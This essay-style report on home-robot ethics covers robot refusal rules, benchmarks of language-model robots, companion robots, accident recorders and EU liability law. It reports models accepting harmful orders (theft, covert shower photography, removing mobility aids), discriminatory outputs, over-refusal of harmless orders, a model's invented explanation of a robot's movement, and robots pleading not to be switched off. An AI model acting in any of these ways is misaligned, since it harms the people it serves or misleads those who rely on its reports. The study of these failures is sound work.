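The speaker's role matters because not everyone is allowed to give every order. In Briggs and Scheutz's software, a supervisor can oblige the robot to pursue ordinary goals, but only an administrator can order certain reserved ones. A family could make the parents administrators and let only them give orders involving knives. The robot would then have to recognise the girl's voice over the television, and decide what to do if she says her father gave permission. It could go upstairs and ask him, which is slow but reliable.

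Permissibility needs the most facts. The robot would have to know what the girl wants to cut, how well she handles a knife, and whether anybody is with her. Briggs and Scheutz combine this condition with the previous one in a rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Robot α adopts goal φ if it has an obligation to achieve φ and no permission to leave φ undone. Another rule gives it that permission whenever φ is unsafe, meaning that φ could possibly harm anyone, including the robot. A bread knife could possibly cut any person who asks for it, so a robot that applied the rule strictly would refuse the father too. Since the rules contain no probabilities, a designer would have to add an exception that distinguishes him from his daughter.

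The researchers demonstrated an exception with a Nao robot standing at the edge of a surface. A person told it to walk forward, and it declined because its sonar detected no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, it objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and at the next order it walked. Accepting such a promise is reasonable for a small robot with an engineer beside it, but a girl who wants a knife will also promise to be careful. Briggs and Scheutz describe no test of whether the speaker is sincere or able to keep the promise.

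The first order to walk passed the safety rule because the robot had not yet detected the drop. Similarly, a robot might accept the girl's order and find out only when it reaches her that her baby brother is crawling across the cardboard. It would therefore have to check the conditions again before letting go of the knife.

The software also chooses a reason for each refusal from explanations the programmers wrote by hand. The reason should be the true one. If the robot tells the girl that it doesn't know how to fetch knives, she may offer to show it.

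Briggs and Scheutz call their demonstrations proofs of concept. In one, the robot refuses an order because the speaker lacks the right role. They also planned tests in which people would order a Nao robot to knock down towers of soda cans. All five conditions concern the order, and none covers what happens after a refusal. The girl may climb onto the worktop and take the knife herself, so bringing her blunt scissors would probably be safer than only refusing.

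### Harmful orders to robots that run on language models

Many newer robots interpret orders with a language model instead of handwritten conditions. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested four chatbots available in December 2023: ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2. The researchers asked each chatbot to imagine controlling a robot with arms, and to rate tasks as acceptable or unacceptable and as feasible or impossible. The tasks included 31 harmful ones, such as theft and blackmail.

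HuggingChat rated ten harmful tasks acceptable, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. All four accepted taking mobility aids away from their users. All four rejected a task called "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted regularly photographing a shower room. People who want a robot to do such a thing will rarely name the crime, so the robot has to recognise it from the actions they request.

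Every chatbot also rated some harmful tasks feasible, from four for Copilot to 17 for ChatGPT. The researchers count these ratings as failures too. That seems too strict, because a chatbot can truthfully call a theft feasible and still refuse to steal.

The researchers treat a robot's language model like an aircraft part, so one dangerous failure makes it unsafe until somebody has found and corrected the cause. All four chatbots failed by that standard in a single run of the test. One run is too few to estimate how often a family would encounter such a failure, and no robot carried out any of the tasks.

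The same team tested GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, Mistral 7B, for discrimination. The models completed sentences about how a robot would treat people with various characteristics. GPT-3.5 predicted that people described as "Gypsy" would have dirty rooms, but not people described as "Romani", although the two words refer to the same group. When asked who should help to cook dinner, it nearly always chose a person without a disability over a person with one, whatever the disability. Mistral 7B chose disgust as the robot's facial expression on seeing a Christian, Muslim or Jewish person.

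The sentences gave the models almost no information except the characteristic, while a home robot would also know who in the family likes cooking. But a designer might have good reasons to tell a robot about a resident's religion or disability, such as respecting dietary rules, and would then have to make sure that the information didn't affect anything else. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports that the researchers, whose study appeared in a journal that year, want independent safety certification and warn against making a language model the only system controlling a home robot.

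Newer models do better, though many still accept most harmful orders. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026. Each model controlled a simulated care robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor, and received 270 harmful orders, such as giving one patient the medication labelled for another, or refusing water to a patient who speaks a foreign language. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

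On average, 54.4% of responses violated the principles, ranging from 6.3% for the best model to 98.1% for the worst. The table gives averages for the main families of models.

| Model family | Responses that violated the principles |
|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13.5% |
| Gemini (Google) | 28.0% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 36.9% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 63.4% |
| Gemma (Google) | 64.4% |
| Llama (Meta) | 80.7% |

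The first three families are proprietary, while anyone can download the other three and run them on a robot without an internet connection. Larger and newer downloadable models did better, but fine-tuning on medical material made no significant difference overall. For the 17 worst models, Nakao and Takemoto tried adding reminders to behave responsibly. The average rate of violations fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and one model began to refuse nearly all harmless orders as well.

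Orders that sounded plausible were harder for the models to refuse than openly destructive ones. One of the harmful orders was to ignore an emergency alarm, which may be reasonable at home when someone has just burnt the toast. Another was to increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine, which could be a proper instruction from a doctor. To check the conditions of role and permissibility, the robot needs facts that are not in the wording of the order, so better training on wording alone will not solve this problem.

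Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote all 270 orders as harmless ones. The models refused 11.9% of these on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 46.3%. Within the Claude and Gemini families, models with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless orders.

If ten of every 1,000 orders in a home were harmful, a robot that performed like the average model would obey about five of them and refuse about 118 harmless orders. About 96% of its refusals would then be mistakes. The real share may be lower, because the harmless orders in the test, unlike most requests in a home, closely resembled the harmful ones. Even so, a family would probably hear many more mistaken refusals than justified ones.

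### Questions that sound like consent

*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, by Jackson and Williams, explains how a robot can wrongly imply that it is willing to obey an order by asking for clarification. Many robots generate the question automatically as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before any moral reasoning takes place. If a girl in a kitchen with four knives says "bring me the knife" and the robot asks whether she means the bread knife or the carving knife, she can reasonably conclude that it will bring her either, even if it would refuse both.

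A girl's older brother might overhear the robot's question and conclude that she is allowed to have a knife. In experiments, people misjudged what the robot was willing to do and applied the relevant moral norm less strictly in that situation. For each effect, a preliminary analysis found that the data were more than 1,000 times as likely if the effect existed as if it did not. This is strong evidence that the effects exist, but it doesn't establish how large they are or whether they last beyond the conversation.

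Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, argue that talking robots can influence human morality more than other technologies do, because people naturally see robots as moral agents. The students who blamed Robovie for refusing them a prize treated it as one. A child who grows up with a talking robot may hear thousands of its questions, but these experiments all involved much shorter exposure.

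Jackson and Williams propose that a robot judge every possible meaning of an ambiguous order before replying. For the girl's request, the robot would list the knives she might mean and check whether it would be acceptable to bring each one. If only the butter knife is acceptable, it can offer that and explain that it won't bring her a sharp one. It needs to ask which knife she means only if more than one is acceptable. If none is, it refuses without asking. The method depends on how well the robot judges each meaning, but it prevents a mistake that even a robot with perfect judgement would make if it asked first.

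The tone of a refusal can also affect what people think is permissible. If a boy wants a third biscuit, "I'd rather not" is enough, and a stern lecture would be misjudged. If he orders the robot to hide his grandmother's walking frame, "I'd rather not" makes cruelty sound like a matter of taste, and the robot should tell him that she could fall. Since many refusals will be mistakes, the robot should also avoid accusing anyone. It can tell a man that it won't bring him the drain cleaner while a toddler is beside him, without suggesting that he meant any harm.

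### Company and pretended feeling

Someone who tells a robot that he is lonely has not given it an order, and none of the five conditions covers the robot's reply. The robot could offer to play cards or to phone his sister. It could also say that it missed him while he was out, which would be untrue.

Robert and Linda Sparrow's *In the hands of machines?* (2006) describes an imagined home for older people in which robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents. The only people residents ever need to talk to are one another, relatives and community workers. The Sparrows object that robots would reduce human contact and deceive people into believing that a machine cares about them and is pleased to see them. Amanda and Noel Sharkey later raised the same concerns, and added that robots could make older people feel like objects and restrict their freedom. They also expected robots to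 improve some people's lives if introduced carefully.

Defenders of companion robots can reply that people are deceived only if they believe something false. The Ethics Centre's *Can robots solve our aged care crisis* cites an overview of research by McMaster University in which older adults preferred a robot that could interact like a real person but were not fooled by it, since they regarded the relationship as "counterfeit". A man who knows that his robot feels nothing can still enjoy its greeting, much as he might enjoy a novel without believing it.

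This is a better response to the objection that robots deceive people than to the objection that robots isolate them. The same older adults worried that robots would reduce human contact, and company that people regard as fake may not do much to relieve loneliness.

The reply is also weaker for people with dementia. The researcher Wei Qi Koh says in AusDoc's *'Are we deliberately deceiving patients?'* that some people have thought a robotic pet had died when its battery ran out, so they evidently believed it had been alive. Human carers also tell people with dementia white lies, to spare them distress or loss of dignity. But a good carer chooses each lie for a person she knows and can drop it if it upsets him, whereas a manufacturer chooses the same pretence for every buyer.

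Another defence is that there are too few carers. According to an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, advocates hope that robots will ease the burden on a shrinking younger generation and cut costs. This is a better argument for robots that do chores than for robots that keep people company. If a machine does an old man's laundry, his daughter can spend that hour talking to him, but the robot doesn't determine whether she does, or whether a care company uses the saving to employ fewer people.

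Defenders also need evidence that robots reduce loneliness. AusDoc reports that studies of robotic pets and virtual reality suggest they reduce detachment and apathy among older people with cognitive illness. That is a benefit, but someone who is engaged with a robotic cat can still be lonely. The strength of the evidence also depends on what researchers compare the robot with. Almost any activity is likely to do better than no activity, but critics are worried about the loss of visits, which that comparison does not test.

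Suppose a robot lowers a man's score on a loneliness scale by three points, and each weekly visitor lowers it by two. If both his daughters stop their weekly visits because he now has company, he ends up one point lonelier than before. A trial that kept the number of visits constant would still show a three-point improvement. To test the critics' objection, researchers would have to let families decide how often to visit, count the visits, and continue the trial after the robot's novelty had worn off.

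### Moxie and the end of a service

The American company Embodied launched Moxie in 2020. IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* described it as a companion for children aged about six to nine. Moxie told stories, asked questions and learned about its owner. It was meant to teach skills such as taking turns. It cost $799, according to Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'*.

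In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing. Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* reports that a prospective backer had withdrawn at short notice. Moxie's abilities depended on a constant connection to an AI system in the cloud, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), so customers could expect their robots to stop working within days. Embodied offered no refunds, except perhaps to people who had ordered in the previous 30 days. Aftermath, the website that broke the story, reported that the company had enclosed a letter to help parents explain the news to their children.

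Parents posted videos of children crying and saying goodbye to their robots. The videos show that some children were distressed, but not how many or for how long. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025) uses the shutdown to study whom people hold responsible for a child's suffering after such a loss. Embodied is an obvious candidate because it designed Moxie to be a trusted companion and made it depend on the company's survival.

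In a case study of the companion robot Moxie, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) observe that makers put much more work into the beginning of a user's relationship with a robot than into its end. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) argues that the loss of an artificial companion has no equivalent in nature. When a company retires the software, all users lose their companions at once, with no illness to prepare them, no gradual loss of contact and no chance of a reunion, though Moxie's owners had at least a few days' warning.

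*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines online communities of people who had lost AI companions. Users who grieved intensely also tended to see the chatbot as strongly human. Those who thought a change to their companion was reversible kept trying to repair it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. The study covers only chatbots without bodies, and people who post about a loss are probably more upset than those who don't. The findings may still be useful to families, since a child who chooses when to put a robot away may cope better than one whose robot suddenly stops working.

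Even switching a robot off for the night can be upsetting. *It was Tragic* (2025) reports that people who watched an industrial robot switch off associated the movement with death. The researchers questioned them immediately afterwards, so the feeling may have passed quickly. Designers could easily avoid upsetting people by having the robot park itself and lower its arms instead of slumping.

*Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) recounts how Jibo, an earlier home robot, told its owners that its servers would soon shut down, said "I've really enjoyed our time together", and danced for the last time. The warning gave the owners time to prepare. Jibo's claim of enjoyment was the kind of pretence the Sparrows object to, and it may also have made the parting harder.

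People who depend on a robot lose practical help when its service ends, as well as grieving for it. Heise notes that Moxie was intended particularly for children with special social and emotional needs, whose parents also lost a teaching aid. The Ethics Centre describes ElliQ, a talking device that can remind people to take their medication. If ElliQ's service ended overnight, its users would lose those reminders along with its company. Neo's owners would face a similar risk, since 1X employees guide the robot through unfamiliar tasks.

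### Rules for a robot that keeps people company

The critics' objections lead to stricter rules of conduct than the defenders' replies, and the difference is clearest in particular situations:

| Situation | Rule for critics of companion robots | Rule for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| A resident comes home | Greet him without claiming to be happy | Show pleasure if he knows that it is an act and likes it |
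| He asks whether the robot loves him | Tell him that it has no feelings | Tell him the truth if he means the question seriously, but play along in a game |
| He talks to the robot all evening | Suggest that he phone a friend | Suggest it if he has asked for such reminders |
| His family wants to visit less often | Never count the robot's company as a visit | Let him decide whether the robot is enough |
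| The service is about to end | Give the facts and the date | Give the facts and the date, with a farewell if he wants one |

The critics' rule about visits is better than the defenders' rules. The defenders' rules respect the choices of people who understand what a robot is, but a man who would otherwise have no one to talk to has not really chosen a robot over human company. The rule about visits also applies to his family and carers, because the robot can't make anyone come. The Sparrows propose including older people in deliberation about whether to use robots in aged care at all, which would give them a say before a care company buys the machines.

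The defenders seem to be right about greetings. A cheerful "welcome home" deceives nobody who understands the machine, and a robot that kept reminding people that it has no feelings would be tiresome. With a six-year-old or a person with dementia, who may not understand, the robot should keep to behaviour that implies less feeling, such as turning towards whoever is speaking.

Both sides can agree that robots should be banned from using affection to sell things. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* raises the possibility of a robot that claims to love its owner and asks him to buy it brothers and sisters. A robot also should not beg its owner to keep paying for a subscription, or plead with him not to turn it off. Any company that charges by the month will be strongly tempted to build robots that do these things.

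Replies are hardest when both honesty and pretence hurt. Suppose a woman with dementia asks the robot when her husband, who died ten years ago, will be home. The truth may grieve her as if she were hearing it for the first time, and she may ask again in an hour. If the robot answers that he is at work, she may wait up for him. It could instead ask what he is like, which lets her talk about him and tells her nothing false. If she still wants to know when he is coming, the robot should call her daughter.

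## Recording, explaining and answering for what a robot did

Imagine that Irene, who is 82, lives alone with a two-armed robot on wheels that her daughter bought. The robot gets stuck in the hall while carrying the laundry. A remote operator takes over and reverses it just as Irene comes out of the bathroom behind it. The robot knocks her over, and she breaks her hip.

In this invented accident, the timeline starts when the operator orders the robot to reverse.

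| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | The robot starts to reverse at half a metre per second |
| 0.4 | A rear sensor detects Irene 90 centimetres away. The software considers stopping, but a rule gives the operator's orders priority, so it only sends a warning |
| 1.0 | The warning appears in the operator's headset |
| 2.0 | The operator presses stop |
| 2.2 | The robot hits Irene |
| 2.3 | The order to stop reaches the robot |

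Irene remembers only that the robot came at her backwards. Without a record, the company could blame a careless operator, and nobody outside the company could check that claim.

### The ethical black box

*The case for an ethical black box* (2017), by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, proposes a robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. According to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield wants the law to require one in every robot.

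*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for a robot's data recorder. The recorder stores dated entries until its memory is full, then overwrites the oldest. An entry can contain sensor readings, camera images, sound, motor commands, the motors' actual positions, typed orders and replies, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does.

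To explain Irene's fall, an investigator would need to know the rear sensor's reading, the operator's order, that the software had rejected the option of stopping, which software version was running, and who was in control. The draft has fields for sensor readings and motor commands, but none specifically for rejected options or for who was in control. A manufacturer could put these in the spare fields. The robot's version number is optional and appears only once, in the entry that describes the robot, so an update on the night after the accident could replace it.

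The draft makes some descriptive details compulsory, such as the robot's name, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it. But for entries about the robot's operation, it requires little more than the time and a checksum, a number that helps to detect corrupted data. A recorder could therefore comply without storing any sensor readings, movements or decisions. Winfield and his colleagues published the draft to invite comments, but a law based on it would have to make many more fields compulsory.

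*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that the recorder also store the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning, so that an investigator can find out why it made a wrong decision. This would work well for Winfield's consequence engine, which scores each option, but less well for a neural network, whose internal states nobody can simply read as reasons.

### Investigating staged accidents

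Jirotka and Winfield's project, RoboTIPS, tested the recorder by having volunteers investigate mock accidents. In July 2022, five volunteers and a Pepper humanoid acted out one involving a care robot. Two investigators inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and examined the robot's log. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that they correctly worked out the robot's role. In a second mock case, in June 2023, other investigators found out why a robotic dog had begun to distress a girl who was attached to it. This time the team staged only the investigation, partly because acting out psychological harm to a child raised ethical problems.

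*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a third case. A volunteer played a warehouse worker wearing a powered frame that helped him lift boxes. He scuffled with a colleague, who fell. He then carried on working alone, against his manager's advice, until a box fell on him. As planned, the team cut the power to the frame while he was not moving a box.

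The investigators could not tell whether the worker had pushed his colleague. The log showed no movement of the frame's arms, but a fault had prevented it from recording the signals from his muscles. They were much more confident about the second accident, because every reading had dropped to zero when he fell, which pointed to a loss of power.

Winfield and colleagues call this evidence unambiguous, but they acknowledge that a row of zeros could mean the recorder itself had failed. They therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working. The recorder also took readings only once a second, so it would have captured only one or two moments between the detection of Irene and the collision.

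The investigators found the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool that could plot or replay it. They thought they should have studied the log before interviewing the witnesses, but warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. For example, a log of Irene's accident that showed a warning and then a collision, but not the transmission delays, would make the operator seem slow to respond.

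The trials suggest that outsiders can use such a log, but they don't establish how much it helps, because no second team investigated the same accidents without it. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes an online role-play in which participants act as witnesses to a robot accident. This method might make such comparisons easier.

Investigators also have to decide which recorded events helped cause the accident. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) recommends why-because analysis, in which investigators test each suspected cause by asking whether the accident would still have happened without it. In the paper's fictional example, a neighbour finds an elderly woman called Rose on the floor while her robot wanders about.

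The analysis treats Rose's fall and the robot's failure to call for help as two accidents. Rose fell because she climbed on a chair to reach a high cupboard, so the robot did not cause her fall. It failed to call for help because a cleaner's disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its sensors, and it had lost its connection to the hub that linked the devices in Rose's home. Rose had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it would not have worked anyway, because its signal went through the same hub. The robot had repeatedly announced the connection problem to Rose, who probably did not understand it. One recommendation is that the robot should alert an engineer instead, over a backup connection.

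In Irene's case, the collision would not have happened without the order to reverse. It would probably not have happened without the priority rule either, since the robot would have had 90 centimetres to brake. Both are causes, but only the rule is likely to cause the same accident in another home.

Aviation investigators keep learning from accidents separate from assigning blame. The information they collect in major investigations can be used only to improve safety, which encourages staff to speak openly. Winfield and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that no comparable process existed for home robots, so a family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. An independent investigator would be better, because the manufacturer has an interest in blaming the operator.

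### The cost to privacy

A recorder that could explain Irene's fall would also record much of her private life. Saving one 100-kilobyte camera image every second would take about 3 terabytes a year, while saving a 100-byte text entry every second would take about 3 gigabytes. Storage is cheap enough for a company to keep both, so limits on recording should depend on what investigators need.

Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while those in cars may keep as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would be enough to cover Irene's collision, but not to show how a robot developed a dangerous behavior over several weeks. A home robot could therefore keep its decisions for a year and its images for two days. After a collision, it would lock both against overwriting. Irene and her daughter would also need a button to lock the records, since a robot that failed to detect a fall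 would not lock them itself.

Somebody also has to control access to the robot's records. Tau's chief executive told CBS News that the company has "full control" over the data its robots collect. This may protect customers from hackers, but after an accident it would leave the evidence with a company that might be at fault. Encrypted storage that opens only with Irene's consent or a court order would be fairer, and it would also prevent her daughter from checking how often she gets up at night.

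Leaving out personal data altogether is harder. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an imagined hospital vacuum cleaner that records its main decisions but nothing personal. In a home where Irene is the only resident, even "person detected behind robot" is information about her. Recording is probably worth this loss of privacy for a robot heavy enough to break her hip, but not for a small robot vacuum.

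### What a resident, an investigator and a court need

Irene will want to know why the robot did not stop and whether it could happen again. An investigator needs the sequence of events in enough detail to test possible causes. A court also needs to know what the company knew about the danger and who approved the design.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers developed IEEE 7001, a standard for such explanations. Winfield and colleagues describe the draft, which has separate transparency scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers. The table summarises two of these scales as they apply to robots.

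| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and replays the situation around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A dated log of sensor readings, users' commands and movements |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes the main decisions |
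| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Level 4 would have helped Irene most, because she could have used it before the accident. If her daughter had asked what the robot would do with someone behind it, an accurate answer would have been that it would stop unless an operator was steering it. She might then have complained or returned the robot.

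For lawyers, the draft starts with certified quality management and adds an ethical risk assessment, an ethical governance process and complete audit trails. An audit trail might show that an engineer had objected to the priority rule, while a certificate would not show whether the rule was reasonable.

A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so providing a user manual is enough. Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system "compliant" would therefore be misleading. A buyer would learn more by asking which level the robot reaches for each group.

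Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, argue that people can trust autonomous robots only if they know which ethical principles the robots apply and the robots apply them predictably. A robot that learns from experience may not meet these conditions. Alaieri and Vellino point out that AlphaGo's developers had difficulty explaining some of its mistakes and best moves. They add that even a correct decision can look wrong to someone who cannot follow the calculation, and who therefore needs an explanation to assess it.

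Alaieri and Vellino are right that a known principle is easier to criticise. But the rule that gave the operator priority was simple, known to the engineers and perfectly predictable, and it contributed to Irene's broken hip. People also trust bus drivers without knowing their ethical principles, because the drivers have licences and most journeys end safely. Alaieri and Vellino accept that repeated good experiences help build trust, and for a learning robot, a record of them may be better evidence than a known principle.

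A robot that plans with a language model can explain its actions on request, but the explanation may not give the real cause. If Irene asks why the robot reversed, the model may reply that it was making room for her, even though the operator gave the order and the model played no part. Even when the model did choose the movement, it could give a plausible reason that had no influence on the choice.

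An investigator can test a robot's stated reason by rerunning the same software on the recorded data with one fact changed. If the robot still reverses in the simulation without Irene in the scene, making room for her was not the reason. The test requires the exact software version, and probably many runs, because a model's output may vary between runs. Until someone has run this test, investigators should treat the robot's explanation like a witness's statement, which Winfield and his co-authors recommend checking against physical evidence.

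### Who should answer for the fall

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for an accident they only partly controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the company and its technology. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues report that Elish studied serious accidents in aviation, the nuclear industry and autonomous vehicles.

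Irene's operator is in this position. The operator gave the last order before the fall, and the company can easily find out who was on duty. But the operator reacted within a second of the warning, and the order to stop arrived a tenth of a second too late. If the headset showed only the view ahead, the operator could not have seen Irene either. An operator who had been watching a film or had ignored the warning would deserve more blame.

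The manufacturer bears the most responsibility because it chose the priority rule, the cameras and how much delay to accept. If another firm employs the operators, that firm should answer for their training and for how many robots each must watch. There is no responsibility gap here, because any engineer could foresee that a reversing robot might hit someone.

The supplier of the robot's language model should answer for faults in the model and for failing to disclose known weaknesses. In this accident, the supplier may have nothing to answer for. Irene's daughter would share the blame if she had switched off a safety feature or ignored a recall, but she is not to blame for a rule she had never heard of. Irene did nothing wrong by leaving her bathroom. Alaieri and Vellino argue that users should bear full responsibility when they deliberately use a robot to hurt someone, but nobody did that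 here.

This division depends on being able to show who decided what. Alaieri and Vellino cite guidelines for computing professionals under which people are answerable for producing or using such machines. That fits Irene's case, since several people can each answer for part of the accident.

### Product liability in the European Union

If Irene lives in the European Union, her claim may fall under its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so the older rules still cover a robot that went on sale before then. Member states had until 9 December to write it into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third of them had published draft bills by June, so some may be late.

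Irene would have to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She would not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the product's intended users and any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. A robot sold to help older people should therefore be safe around someone who cannot move out of its way quickly.

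The directive counts software as a product, so the supplier of a defective model can be liable along with the manufacturer. Many home robots come from American or Chinese companies, and when the manufacturer is outside the Union, the importer is liable too. A company that builds robots for its own cleaning service also counts as a manufacturer.

The directive is less clear about remote operators. It covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, but courts may have to decide whether a person steering the robot from elsewhere provides such a service. If the robot was defective, the manufacturer owes Irene the same amount even if an outside operator also made a mistake. If the robot had no defect and the operator was careless, Irene would have to rely on other national law.

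A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the defect came from software or updates still under its control. This exception should cover many habits that a robot learns in a home. The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That argument would hardly work for a robot that reversed into someone, because cars have made this danger known for more than a century.

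Evidence is often the hardest part of such a claim. Once Irene shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective unless the company proves otherwise. But a company that never installed a recorder has no log to disclose, so this rule gives it little reason to install one. Irene could still rely on another presumption if the case were too technically complex for her to prove and she showed that a defect was likely. She would have three years to sue, but a recorder that kept only 25 hours of data would have overwritten its record of the accident by the next evening.

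### Machinery rules and safety standards

The EU Machinery Regulation sets requirements that a machine must meet before it goes on sale. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*). Machines that go on the market earlier must comply with the old directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, so companies and authorities may disagree about whether it covers a particular home robot.

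As adopted in 2023, the Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data about their software's safety-related decisions and to keep it for a year. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a black-box recorder. But the data is meant for authorities checking whether a machine complies, not for families who want an explanation.

Manufacturers may also have to consider the EU's AI Act. Both it and the Machinery Regulation could apply to a vision system that detects people, for example, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. EU lawmakers amended the Machinery Regulation in 2026 to fit better with the AI Act. The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI built into products apply only from 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline simplification omnibus packages*.

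Engineers can also follow international standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers mobile servant robots, among others. The hazards it lists include incorrect decisions by the robot and people failing to notice it, both of which would be relevant to Irene's accident. The International Organization for Standardization has been revising the standard to cover service robots in general. It has also been preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, such as two-legged humanoids, but that standard would not establish what is safe in a bathroom doorway because it is meant for factories. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

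In the United States, Irene's claim would depend mainly on state law. Most states allow claims for defective products without proof of carelessness, and employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. Companies must report dangerous defects to the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek a recall but does not approve home robots before sale.

These rules require robots to be safe, but none requires a robot to weigh duties or choose between people's values. To comply, a robot may need a very small ethical capacity, such as a sensor that makes it stop for a person, but it does not have to consider whether the person wants to be left alone. Under the Product Liability Directive, people can claim compensation for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. If Irene's robot told her daughter one of Irene's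 secrets, Irene could not claim for the embarrassment under the directive.

British Standard 8611 lists 20 ethical hazards, including deception, addiction and loss of privacy, and advises designers on how to reduce them. But it is only guidance, so a manufacturer can ignore it and still sell its robots.

### Repairs and off switches

Compensation would help Irene, but the same rule could still injure someone else. The manufacturer should change the software so that an automatic stop overrides a remote order, and give operators a view of what is behind the robot. It could send the software change to every robot it has sold, but would first have to check that operators could still free a robot trapped against furniture.

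Irene also needs a way to stop the robot herself. Tau's operators can make a robot lie down, but only if the connection works and an operator is paying attention. In an opinion column in Mint, Mala Bhargava describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection during a demonstration in Beijing in 2026, collapsed and kept jerking. Staff had to pin it down to switch it off. She argues that home robots need a physical switch that cuts the power that moves them and doesn't depend on Wi-Fi, an app or any action by the robot.

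Cutting the power can also be dangerous. A two-legged robot may fall on the person who pressed the switch, and a robot arm may drop a pan or lock around someone's wrist. In the staged warehouse accident, the stiffened frame prevented the paramedic from moving the injured man's arm. Winfield and colleagues recommended a fail-safe system to keep the frame from freezing under load. When the power goes off, Irene's robot should brake its wheels and support whatever it is holding, but still let a person push its arms away.

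The switch must also be within reach. A woman on the floor can't reach a button on the robot's shoulder, so the robot needs another near its base. Irene could wear a wireless button as well, but she might forget it, as Rose forgot her bracelet. None of these switches should cut the power to the recorder, which needs its own small battery to keep recording after someone presses stop.
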